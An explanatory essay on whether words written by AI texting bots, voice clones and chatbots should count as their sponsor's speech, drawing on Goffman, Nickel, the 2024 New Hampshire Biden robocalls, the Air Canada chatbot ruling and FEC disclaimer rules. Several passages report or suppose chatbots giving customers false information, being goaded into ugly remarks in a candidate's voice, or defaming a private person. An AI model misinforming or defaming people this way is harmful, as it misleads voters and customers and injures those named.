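# Should AI-amplified speech count as its sponsor's speech?

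## Who stands behind AI-amplified speech, and what it means to count it as theirs

AI-amplified speech is any message that an AI system writes, adapts, repeats or spreads for someone who wants to influence an audience. Its sponsor is the person or organisation that pays for it or on whose behalf it goes out. Sponsors have used chatbots for years, and McNealy (2023), in *Who's Liable?*, mentions their use in advertising campaigns, financial and legal services, and elections.

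Rules about who is responsible for a message mostly assume that someone read it before it went out, as when a candidate reads a speechwriter's draft or an advertiser approves a script. That assumption fails when an AI system composes replies on the spot from a sponsor's facts and instructions, because the sponsor sees the sentences only afterwards in a log, if at all. Whether those sentences should count as the sponsor's own is a question of attribution, which means treating a message as a particular party's for some purpose. Attribution is separate from tracing, which means finding out who that party is. A journalist can trace a text message to a company even if no one has decided whether the company is responsible for it.

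### From the sponsor to the listener

An AI-amplified message usually involves several parties. The sponsor hires a consultant, who hires an operator, the person or firm that sets up and runs the AI system. The operator builds on a developer's model. The output then goes from an account or phone number to a listener over a platform, such as a phone network or social media site. One party may fill several of these roles, and two firms may share one, as when the texting company Subtext and the AI company aKillion launched a product for political campaigns together (Subtext, 2026).

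Most of the parties behind the AI texts sent to voters before Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election are publicly known. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the sponsor was Defend Our Courts, a group that wanted the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to win. Its cofounder Joe Bachman, who is also managing partner of the political consultancy Polaris Strategy Group, brought in Convos, a startup that sells AI texting to campaigns. Convos, the operator, trained its product on Taylor's voting history and policy positions and on the election details that voters asked about, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. More than 1.1 million voters received texts, and over 10,000 replied. Taylor's campaign told the station that it could not control what outside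 groups did, so on its account she had no say in how the bot described her record.

For text messages, phone carriers act as the platform. They filter spam, but HuffPost (2020) reported that they were reluctant that year to judge which political messages were legitimate, and that a nonprofit called Campaign Verify began checking the identity of federal campaigns, parties and political committees. Ten people in political texting and campaigns complained to HuffPost that the service did not work and provided little information about itself. The recipient sees a phone number and some words. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who receives up to five political texts a day, told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

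The bots that campaigns used in the 2026 US midterm elections work in much the same way as the Wisconsin one. The client provides biographies, policies and event information, as Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports of Convos. The vendor gives this material and instructions on how to engage voters to a large language model, a program that composes text by predicting what comes next. A human almost always writes the short opening message, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told Javaid, and the AI takes over when the recipient replies. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, says its answers arrive within 30 seconds and in any language.

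CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by October 2026, AI texting bots could hold thousands of conversations a day with voters, recording what they cared about and in some cases trying to change their minds. At that pace, no campaign worker can approve the replies before they go out. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used the bots although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

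Carroll distinguishes Convos from ChatGPT and Gemini because it draws only on material from the client. That limits the facts available to the bot, but a system that takes any question in any language still has to generate wording that nobody supplied. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a texting firm that works for progressives, gave Javaid two reasons for avoiding the technology: a chatbot may give out false information, and people can lead one into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice.

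Machine-written text reaches fewer people than the totals suggest. Vector Political, another vendor, had sent 2.5 million texts by July 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts, which is close to the rate in Wisconsin. The other recipients saw only the opening message. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said some people talk to the bot for hours.

### Animator, author and principal

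The word "speaker" covers several roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished in *Forms of Talk*. The animator physically produces the words. Goffman called this individual "the talking machine", meaning a human body making sounds. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say", the party whose position the words establish.

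In casual conversation one person speaks the words, composes them and is committed to what they say. Goffman was interested in cases where different people fill these roles, such as when an interpreter translates a politician's speech as it happens. The interpreter speaks the words, a speechwriter composed the original, and only the politician is committed to it. Campaign texts also separated these roles before AI had much to do with them. Fortune (2024) collected a sample of the texts Americans received that year, including messages in the names of Tim Walz, James Carville and Nancy Pelosi, and hardly anyone can have supposed that Pelosi typed her own messages.

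With a midterm texting bot, software is the animator and a language model does most of the author's work, so only the sponsor could be the principal. The author is the new part, because Goffman's authors were people who knew what they meant and could explain it if asked. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it has no position of its own to defend, and nobody can hold it to one.

One way of dealing with this is to redefine the author's role. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) renames Goffman's author the "designer", who works out how to say something, while the principal is the one who has something to say. In its account of academic publishing, several parties can share a role, and AI can do much of the design while the human scholar remains principal, because the scholar decides which passages to keep, revises them and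 stands behind the result.

That argument applies only partly to texting bots, because it depends on a human reviewing the text, and nobody does that in a live conversation. If the sponsor is still the principal of the bot's replies, it must be because the sponsor commissioned the conversations, chose the material and set the aim. Some philosophers doubt that this is enough. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* sets out the worry that we normally excuse people for what they could neither control nor foresee, unless they were negligent, and that a learning system may produce words of that kind. A sponsor who deploys a bot because it improvises can foresee that it will say unplanned things, though not which ones. How much that should count is one of the main points on which the positions below disagree.

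Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, objected that Goffman had analyzed the speaker in detail but treated the hearer as a simple recipient. In his example, a woman named Ann retells a blunder at the dinner table by her husband Don, who had asked friends with a new house whether they chose their wallpaper or had to accept it. Ann is the animator, and Don is author and principal of the quoted remark. But Don is also a hearer, sitting beside her, and the video shows him moving into position before she quotes him and matching her laughter as it builds. Goodwin concluded that hearers help to construct what a speaker is doing while it happens. A voter chatting with a bot has a more direct influence, since the voter's message is part of the input from which the model computes its reply. A voter who spends an hour goading a campaign bot into an ugly remark has helped to produce that remark.

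Goffman also used the term "figure" for a character depicted in talk, and AI makes figures easy to create. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) recounts how two challengers to Representative Don Beyer in the 2024 campaign put an AI avatar of him into a live debate he had declined to join. Beyer was the figure, and he was not committed to anything the avatar said. If the performance had a principal, it was the challengers, who staged it.

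### Four senses of "counting as the sponsor's speech"

People who ask whether a bot's words are "really" the sponsor's may have different consequences in mind. They may mean that the message should carry a disclaimer, like those in campaign advertising, telling the reader who paid for it or on whose behalf it goes out. This differs from a notice that the reader is talking to a machine. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose the use of a virtual assistant in the first message, but a bot could comply without naming its sponsor.

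They may mean that the sponsor should register with a public body or file a disclosure report there listing payments, contracts or activities. The voter who gets the text never sees the report, but reporters, rivals and regulators can look it up later.

Or they may mean that the sponsor should pay when the words do harm, as when a bot defames somebody or gives a customer false information. The sponsor may be liable because it was careless, or it may be vicariously liable, which means it is responsible for what someone else did on its behalf even if it was not at fault itself.

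In the remaining sense, counting the bot's speech as the sponsor's would benefit the sponsor, who could challenge a government restriction on the bot as a violation of its own freedom of speech. That claim would be awkward for a sponsor that had disowned the bot's words in a lawsuit over harm, though the law does not always require the same answer in both cases.

A well-known Canadian case shows that a company can be liable for AI-generated speech even when it has no duty to print a disclaimer or file a report, and when the outcome does not depend on any right of free speech. A chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about a reimbursement, and the airline refused to pay. The customer took the airline to a tribunal, where, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it argued that the AI was a distinct legal entity that operated independently. The tribunal held that the chatbot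 was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the information it gave people. Air Canada was therefore liable for a statement that no employee had written.

In its defence, the airline tried to present the text as having no author. The anthropologist Ilana Gershon (2023), in *Bullshit Genres*, expected such attempts to multiply. She argues that new media break up older speaking roles and recombine the pieces, and that AI text offers "non-authorship when needed". In her view, people are so used to texts having owners that a text loses its author only if someone disavows it. An attribution rule determines when that disavowal succeeds.

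### Two meanings of "agent"

The industry's vocabulary makes these questions harder. Santalucia speaks of voters talking to "our agent", and Aaron Sheeks of aKillion offers campaigns "a trained AI employee". In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use* (2023), an AI phone caller named Ashley appears as the candidate's "new campaign staffer".

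In computing, an AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, with the principal's authority and under the principal's control. The law can bind the principal to what the legal agent does within that authority. Software is not a person in law, so it cannot accept an appointment, owe anyone loyalty or pay damages. But Convos is a company and could be a sponsor's legal agent if the sponsor had enough control over its work.

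Confusing the two meanings of "agent" can make it seem that a sponsor must answer for its bot as an employer does for staff, or that a sponsor whose bot strays has the defence available to an employer whose employee went off on business of their own. Neither conclusion follows without further argument. "Principal" is almost as ambiguous. Goffman said he meant it "in the legalistic sense", but his principal is the party whose position the words establish, while the law's is the party who authorised the act. In Wisconsin, Defend Our Courts is the principal in both senses. The two would differ if a group asked a consultant only to survey voters and the consultant used the bot to persuade them.

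### Writing, spreading and conversing

The difficulty of attributing AI-amplified speech to its sponsor depends a good deal on what the AI does. Some systems only write. Consultants use them for speech drafts, social media statements, mail pieces and whole websites, and a person can read the result before it is published. In these cases the model acts as a speechwriter, and few people would hesitate to call the published text the campaign's.

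Other systems distribute messages by picking recipients, posting on a schedule or running hundreds of accounts. Humans may have written every word. The question is then who is behind the accounts and how many people they represent. Astroturfing, or making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, is an old practice that automation makes cheaper.

Systems that converse are the hardest case, because the sponsor has not seen the words and the listener has partly steered them. Ashley was an early example, and the midterm bots are its successors. One product can do all three jobs: draft an opening text, send it to a million phones and argue with whoever answers.

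Six positions on attribution compete in law, platform practice and scholarship:

- Whoever uses an AI system to speak has spoken, and must answer for its words as for any others.
- Whoever pays for a message meant to sway the public should put their name to it, no matter who or what composed it.
- Whoever gives the orders should come forward and register, above all when the orders come from a foreign government.
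- Sponsorship matters less than concealment, so platforms should act against people who mislead others about who runs an account or how many stand behind it.
- Speakers have a right to remain unnamed, and a duty to identify themselves burdens speech that the constitution protects.
- Text from a model is nobody's speech, since no one with something to say chose the words, and it has no claim to protection as speech.

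## The view that an AI's words belong to whoever uses it

The simplest of the six positions treats an AI system as something people speak through, like a typewriter or a megaphone. Its defenders argue that whoever speaks through an instrument is the speaker, and that an AI system is an instrument that cannot answer for anything, since it has no money to pay damages and no standing in court. They conclude that the person who used it must answer for whatever it produced.

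That conclusion also assumes that someone must be held responsible, which is not always true. If lightning sets off a car alarm at night, the neighbours lose sleep and have no one to sue, and a sponsor might claim that a chatbot's mistakes are the same kind of bad luck. The usual reply is that a sponsor who could disown machine-written words would have a strong incentive to let a machine write the risky ones.

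The argument also mixes two grounds for attributing the words to the user, the user's control over them and the absence of anyone else to hold responsible. A person with a megaphone controls every word, but the sponsor of a texting bot controls few, so in the bot's case the argument relies almost entirely on the second ground. Even then it does not pick out one party, because the sponsor, the operator and the developer all use the model in some sense. Most people would exclude the developer because typewriter makers are not responsible for letters typed on their machines, but a developer's training shapes the wording far more than any typewriter does.

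### Ghostwriters, spokespeople, printers and employees

The argument that an AI is its user's instrument holds when a person reviews and approves its words. A senator who delivers a ghostwritten speech is the speaker because she read the draft, could have struck any line and gave it under her own name. An AI draft that a campaign manager approves fits that pattern, but a bot's live replies do not, because no one reviews them before they are sent.

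A spokesperson is a closer match for the live bot. A press secretary answers unexpected questions in her own words, and newspapers report her answers as the government's position. If she gets something wrong, the government can say that she misspoke, and the public usually accepts this if the correction comes quickly. The arrangement works partly because she knows the limits of her brief and may lose her job if she ignores them. A vendor can instruct a chatbot to decline questions outside its brief, but the chatbot has no job to lose if it answers them.

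Printers pose a difficulty for the argument, because a printer runs the machine that produces a pamphlet, but the words are the pamphleteer's. In American defamation law, a party that merely delivers someone else's words is generally liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that they were defamatory. Running the machine is therefore not enough to make someone the speaker. Phone carriers can reasonably compare themselves to printers, but the comparison is weaker for a texting vendor that selects the bot's material and writes its instructions.

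Vicarious liability can make an employer pay for a delivery driver's crash, but it doesn't settle whose act the crash was. Someone could therefore hold that a sponsor should pay for its bot's false statements while denying that the sponsor made them. The distinction matters when a law punishes only people who knowingly lie. The analogy between bots and employees is also legally loose. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes a definition of agency that requires a consensual relationship, and software cannot enter one.

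### Nickel and proxy assertion

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), the philosopher Philip Nickel dropped the comparison with a megaphone but reached a similar conclusion. He argued that some programs that turn data into sentences, such as one that briefed doctors on a baby in intensive care, are more than a medium for human messages. He coined the term "speech actant" for any original source of a message, human or not. A speech actant must produce the content through its own inference and language processing, deliver it, and usually be sensitive to relevance and truth. Its messages must also be able to be insincere.

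A thermometer fails this test because it adds nothing to the reading, and Nickel also excluded translation programs, which pass on messages that already exist. Route directions did better, since Google Maps could direct a driver from Amsterdam to Irkutsk in a sequence of sentences that perhaps no human had ever considered. Directions could also be insincere by design. Nickel imagined a coffee retailer paying the engineers to misstate the fastest route so that drivers passed its shops.

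On this account, the machine lacks responsibility. Philosophers of language separate an utterance's content from its force, which is what a speaker does by uttering it, such as asserting or promising. Nickel held that the machine can supply the content, while the force comes from the person or company that deploys it. He called this "proxy speech" and compared it to an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and lets her choose the brand. Lisa needs some skill with language to do this, but Bart is the one who has to answer if anyone asks why the family bought that flour.

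Nickel's claim is weaker than the instrument argument in that it makes the deploying company's responsibility depend on a rule or custom. He thought that a person, a company or nobody was responsible for artificial speech, and that legal and institutional norms would partly settle which. Without such norms, he warned, companies might use the machine to "muddy the waters". His example was a firm whose ticket-selling bot had missed a recent price rise, and which then claimed that it was not bound by the resulting agreements.

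Other philosophers have studied the same relationship among humans as proxy assertion, where one party asserts something through another. When a spokeswoman announces that her company regrets an oil spill, the company has expressed regret, and she has not lied even if she privately doubts it. The company has authorised her, and the audience knows whom she speaks for. Spokespeople may have some freedom in their wording, which makes the role look suitable for a chatbot.

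One reply is that a proxy may go beyond its instructions. Nickel held Bart responsible "so long as Lisa did her job adequately", which does not settle who is responsible if Lisa, his proxy, does something he never asked for. The programs of 2013 had narrow vocabularies and could hardly go beyond their instructions. A large language model will discuss almost anything, so anyone who deploys one now routinely has to worry about a case that Nickel could treat as marginal.

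Another reply is that a spokeswoman, unlike software, agrees to her role. This seems less damaging, because her agreement mainly protects her, and listeners need only know whom she represents. But that answer makes the listener's knowledge essential. A voter who cannot tell who sent a text cannot treat the sender as asserting anything, so proxy assertion gives no reason to attribute the words to the sponsor. Attributing them then requires some other reason, as it did in New Hampshire in 2024.

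### The New Hampshire robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024, thousands of voters heard a voice like President Biden's on the phone, urging them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, reconstructed how the calls came about.

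Kramer wrote the script and put in "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. At 8:57 on a Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, who ran it through ElevenLabs's voice-cloning software and returned two recordings by 10:13. Kramer's father sent the magician $150. Kramer then gave a recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that places automated calls. He told it to display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. He had found her number in a public filing.

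Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of an affiliate, Life Corporation, to place 9,581 calls that Sunday evening. CyberScoop reported that the carrier Lingo Telecom, by its own count, put 3,978 of them onto the public phone network. Sullivan was out at dinner when strangers began calling her back. Three recipients, James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich, recognised the voice as fake and voted anyway.

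It is not obvious who sponsored the calls. CyberScoop reported that the presidential campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's Democratic challengers, was paying Kramer at the time. Kramer said that the campaign had hired him to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania and knew nothing about the calls. If so, Kramer was the only sponsor of the calls.

The AI supplied only a voice. In Goffman's terms, the software was the animator and Kramer was the author of the script, except for a closing sentence on opting out that Voice Broadcasting suggested. This is therefore an easy case for the instrument argument, but a poor test of what happens when a system writes its own lines. It also shows that "whoever uses it" should not be taken literally, since the magician ran the software. Kramer said the magician did not know what the recording was for, and the voters who later sued did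 not name the magician as a defendant.

Proxy assertion does not explain the case. Biden had not authorised the message, and no listener could have taken it as Kramer's. Kramer is responsible for it as a forger is for a forged letter, because he made it and sent it under another person's name.

### One set of calls, several outcomes

On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Kramer's message was a recording, so the law would have covered it even if a human impressionist had voiced it. Judges hearing private lawsuits can now disagree with the FCC's reading, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that such interpretations do not bind them.

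The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different statute, which forbids transmitting misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate and egregious. A violation does not depend on the content of the message, but the cloned voice served as evidence of Kramer's intent.

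Lingo's penalty was for its own conduct. Carriers rate each call to show other networks how far to trust its caller ID. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine because Lingo had given these calls the highest rating without checking the number, and the company settled for $1 million. Lingo told Fortune (2024) that it was "not involved whatsoever in the production of these calls". Like a printer, it was denying responsibility for the content, but the FCC's charge was about the rating.

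In the criminal case, by contrast, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate (Holly Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*, Associated Press, 2025). He had admitted organising the calls, which he described as a warning about AI and "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll the national party had not sanctioned. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

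The League of Women Voters and the three recipients had meanwhile sued Kramer and the three companies. Free Speech For People, one of the groups representing them, reports in its case history *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* that the companies settled and Kramer never responded. In November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him, ordering him to pay each recipient $7,500 and barring him from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he would pay neither the recipients nor the FCC.

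Nobody in any of these proceedings seriously disputed that the calls were Kramer's. The results differed because each law also had other requirements. Prosecutors had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence attacked the definitions of an election and a candidate. In the civil suit, one state law only requires a recorded political message to identify whom it is for and who paid. Another forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a campaign call comes from, which the false number plainly did. The civil standard of proof was also lower, and the magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that an acquittal does not bar civil claims under different statutes. Because Kramer did not appear, the court could take the factual allegations against him as true, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

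The dialling firms contested responsibility, arguing that Kramer alone answered for the content, that misinformation by itself intimidates nobody, and that none of the three voters suing had believed the call. In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to dismiss the case. The Voting Rights Act forbids attempts to intimidate voters, so it did not matter that they had not been fooled. Voice Broadcasting had also suggested the message's closing sentence, which implied that the firm knew what the message said. Under the telephone law, a firm that does not initiate a call may still be liable if it is deeply involved in the call or knowingly lets a client use its system unlawfully.

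Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation then accepted a *Consent Judgment* (2025) that requires their staff to listen to each recording before a campaign goes out and to keep a signed statement for every caller ID. Like a printer who agrees to read everything he prints, the companies have taken on an editor's job. Reviewing messages in advance is practical for a single recording that goes to ten thousand people, but not for a texting bot's live replies.

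### Airlines, reviews and synthetic actors

Commercial law has gone further than election law in making companies answer for words that no human wrote. The standard example is the Air Canada case. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt was told by the chatbot on the airline's website that he could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

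The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Nickel's imaginary ticket-selling bot had raised nearly the same problem eleven years earlier, except that the firm in his example was trying to escape a contract rather than a negligence claim. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The airline gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling does not address whether more sophisticated software would change the result.

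Utah wrote the same idea into its 2024 law on generative AI. A business accused of breaking a consumer protection statute enforced by the state's consumer division cannot defend itself by saying that the AI made the statement or carried out the act. The provision creates no new violation, so where a statute penalises only knowing deception, the state must still show that the business knew. The Federal Election Commission reached a similar position the same year, when it called the federal ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate's campaign "technology neutral".

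Under the US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, a business's liability depends on how directly it was involved in producing the review. A business may not write, create or sell a review by someone who does not exist, and the agency gave AI-generated reviews as an example. A business that buys reviews of its own products breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known that they were fake. The government can seek civil penalties only for knowing violations. So a business that has a chatbot write reviews by invented customers is in much the same position as one that writes them by hand.

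New York requires more knowledge before anyone is liable. A law signed in December 2025 and effective the following June covers advertisements with a "synthetic performer", a computer-generated figure meant to look like a human performer but not like any identifiable person. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York Enacts First-of-Its-Kind AI Disclosure Law*, whoever produces or creates the advertisement must conspicuously disclose the synthetic performer, but only if they actually know that one appears in it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Publishers and platforms that only carry the advertisement are not liable, which is how the law has long treated printers.

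The New York duty is narrow in other ways. It covers only commercial advertising and exempts audio-only advertisements, so it doesn't apply to a robocall in an invented voice. The required notice discloses that the performer is artificial but doesn't identify who paid. The law may also face a federal challenge, because in the same month President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

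### When publishing the words adopts them

The main objection to this position is that the user of a conversational AI neither wrote the words nor knew what they were. Kramer knew his script by heart, but no one at Air Canada had seen what the chatbot told Moffatt. Calling that answer the airline's speech seems to stretch the idea of speech until it means only that the airline should pay.

Defenders reply that whoever publishes words adopts them. An editor who prints an unsigned article makes it the newspaper's, whoever wrote it. This is convincing for AI drafts that a human approves. It needs adjusting for live conversation, because the sponsor publishes the system before it produces the sentences. Defenders have to say that the sponsor adopted the sentences in advance, much as a person who signs a blank cheque accepts whatever amount someone fills in. The signer may have to pay that amount,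 but didn't know it when signing.

Advance adoption therefore works when the wrong is letting people rely on something false, such as a misquoted refund policy, or leaving out something the law requires, such as the notice on a political message. In these cases the listener's loss is the same whoever composed the sentence. The sponsor gains when people believe the bot, and is usually the party best placed to test it, restrict it or post a warning.

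This view works badly for wrongs that the law defines by what the speaker knew or meant, such as fraud. Someone who accepts responsibility in advance for an AI's words does not thereby know about a particular lie, and is even less likely to know about it when an AI agent acts without prompting. In American defamation law, some claims depend on what the speaker knew, while others require only carelessness. Suppose a campaign's texting bot falsely tells voters that a local shopkeeper has a conviction for theft. As a private person, the shopkeeper generally needs to show only that the campaign was careless, and releasing an untested bot might be careless enough.

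If the bot says the same about the opposing candidate, the candidate must show that the campaign knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A campaign that did not know what its bot was saying could well win that case. Its position would be much weaker if the bot was still repeating the story days after the candidate complained.

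## The view that whoever pays should be named: campaign finance rules

A campaign that did not know what its bot was saying may avoid a defamation verdict, but it still knows that it paid for the bot. Supporters of naming payers rely on this fact, which is true whether a person or a machine wrote the words.

Supporters mainly argue that voters judge a claim partly by who has a stake in it. A warning that a drug-pricing bill will close hospitals reads differently once voters learn that a drug company paid for it. Payment is also easier to establish than authorship, since it usually leaves a record. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court freed corporations to spend on elections but upheld, by eight votes to one, rules requiring them to say who paid and report what they spent.

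### Paying for words and approving them

American rules on broadcast campaign advertising show how a law can name a payer without calling it the author. The eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, the online text of the federal rule in force, sets out three different statements. A candidate who authorises a television or radio advertisement must say in it that he or she approved it. If no candidate authorised the advertisement, the group behind it must declare that it "is responsible for the content of this advertising". Every disclaimer must also identify who paid, as in "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee", the model wording in *Advertising and disclaimers*, a guide by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

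Statements of approval and responsibility commit the person or group making them to the words, which makes that person or group what Goffman called a principal. A candidate cannot honestly approve a reply that a texting bot has yet to write. The "paid for by" line only records who paid, so it stays true whatever the bot writes. The FEC did not extend the spoken statements to the internet, so online notices show only who paid and, where an outside group is paying, whether a candidate authorised the message.

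Naming whoever pays works only when there is a payment to report, and AI makes some persuasion nearly free. A volunteer with an ordinary chatbot subscription can produce hundreds of posts a day, and federal rules deliberately exempt individuals' unpaid political activity online. Disclosure also tells readers little when the payer is a committee created last month, because its name means nothing to them.

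### Who must say "paid for by"

Federal law imposes the most requirements on political committees, the registered groups that raise and spend money to influence federal elections. They include candidates' campaigns, parties and super PACs. Super PACs may take unlimited donations as long as they spend independently of candidates, but they have become less separate from campaigns. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules, lists FEC decisions in *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) that let campaigns and super PACs coordinate on paid canvassing and on texts asking for donations.

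A committee must put a disclaimer on every "public communication", even one that mentions no candidate, as well as on its website and on any batch of more than 500 similar emails. Companies, unions and individuals need one only on public communications that expressly urge a vote for or against a federal candidate or ask for contributions, and on "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election. A company could therefore leave its name off online advertisements accusing a senator of betraying farmers, as long as they didn't expressly tell people how to vote or ask for contributions.

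Disclosure reports cover some of what the notices miss. Committees regularly file reports with the FEC that itemise donors and payees above $200. Other people and groups must file if they spend more than $250 in a year on express advocacy not coordinated with a candidate. But the reports don't include the messages themselves, so a reader might see how much a super PAC paid a texting vendor and learn nothing about what the vendor's bot told voters.

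Much therefore depends on what counts as a public communication. Congress defined the term in 2002 with a list that includes broadcasting, newspapers, mass mailings and telephone banks, plus "any other form of general public political advertising". The list did not mention the internet, which the FEC at first excluded altogether. A federal court rejected that exclusion in 2004, and in 2006 the agency extended the definition to cover advertisements that someone pays to place on another person's website.

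The commissioners then failed for years to agree on small online advertisements. In 2010, Google asked about search advertisements of 95 characters, and the FEC approved its plan without deciding whether they were too small to need a disclaimer. When Facebook asked a similar question in 2011, no answer won the necessary four votes. The FEC began work on a new rule that year and finished it 11 years later, according to its *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022). Of the 149,772 people who commented in 2017, 147,320 called for stronger disclaimer rules or other government action.

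The 2022 rule covers messages "placed for a fee" on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. Readers must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking on anything. If the full disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of the advertisement, a shorter one may name the payer and let readers reach the rest in a single step, such as a click. The duty falls on whoever pays to place the message, "regardless of whether that person originally created, produced, or distributed the communication", so it still applies when a language model writes the advertisement.

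Unpaid posts need no disclaimer under this rule, so an advertiser could avoid one by posting something for free and then paying the platform to show it to more people. In *Technological Modernization* (2024), the FEC closed this gap by extending the rule to messages "promoted for a fee", which it defined as those where the payment goes to the platform itself.

### One message sent four ways

Suppose a super PAC, here called Lakeshore Action, has a language model write: "Senator Jones voted to close your hospital. Vote him out in November." It then spreads the message by four routes. Federal law treats them differently:

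| Route | Must the message name Lakeshore Action? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advertisement on a social media site | Yes | 11 CFR 110.11(a)(1) and (c)(5) |
| Bot texts to 10,000 voters | Unsettled | 11 CFR 100.26 and 100.28 |
| Free posts from 500 automated accounts run by a paid firm | No | 11 CFR 100.26 |
| Post by a paid influencer | No, unless someone pays the platform to boost it | 11 CFR 100.26, with the FEC's January 2024 explanation |

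The 2022 rule was written for paid advertisements. Lakeshore Action must give its name and an address, phone number or website, and state that no candidate authorised the message.

Texts are harder because the definition of a public communication mentions telephone banks but not text messages. *Telephone bank*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a telephone bank as more than 500 calls of an "identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days, and excludes internet messages sent over telephone lines. If a text counts as a call, 10,000 copies of one opening message exceed the threshold. Messages remain substantially similar if they share a template and differ only in details such as the recipient's name, job or location. But a language model can write each voter a separate argument without a template, and a bot's later replies differ from one conversation to the next.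 A sponsor could argue that these messages were not similar enough to count.

In 2002 the FEC also told a company called Target Wireless that short text messages did not need a disclaimer, under the exemption for items too small to carry one conveniently, such as bumper stickers and pens. That reason has weakened now that phones join long texts together, but the commission has had few occasions to address the change. In August 2018 a voter complained about an unsigned text, and the campaign of David Richardson, a candidate for Congress, denied creating it. According to the FEC's case file, *MUR #7478*, the commissioners voted 6–0 in June 2021 to find no reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law.

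A cautious lawyer would tell Lakeshore Action to put "Paid for by" in its first text. Florida requires this of candidates under *Fla. Stat. 106.147*, and it lets sponsors disclose through a link to a website. If a sponsor and recipient exchange several texts on the same day, only the first needs the disclosure. This rule is workable for bots because a person can check the first message even if nobody can check the rest. But Florida's rule does not bind Lakeshore Action, because federal disclaimer rules override state ones for messages solely about federal races.

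The 500 automated accounts fall outside the rule because Lakeshore Action pays the firm that runs them and nobody pays the platform. In its 2024 explanation, the FEC said that the definition applies only when the speaker pays a platform to increase a message's visibility there. That explanation leaves very little room to argue that a super PAC has "placed" a message for a fee by paying a firm to post it, though the wording of the regulation leaves some.

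The commission justified its exemption for influencers by saying that they choose what to share with followers who have sought them out. Its own example settles how the exemption applies to the fourth route: if a committee pays someone to post its video on that person's own page, the video is not a public communication. This reasoning is defensible for a person with opinions and an audience, but it makes no sense for 500 invented people. Software does not choose what to share in the way a person does, and the accounts' followers have been misled about whom they are following. These accounts are the most deceptive of the four routes, yet they do not have to name anyone.

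In both cases Lakeshore Action would still have to report its spending. A reader of the report would probably see the name of a marketing firm and a phrase such as "digital consulting".

### What the commission did about AI

The FEC's one real opportunity to write a rule about AI came in July 2023, when Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked it to clarify that the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. According to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the commissioners voted on September 19, 2024 not to open a rulemaking. They instead adopted an interpretive rule stating that the ban already applies to every technology, from AI-assisted media to forged signatures.

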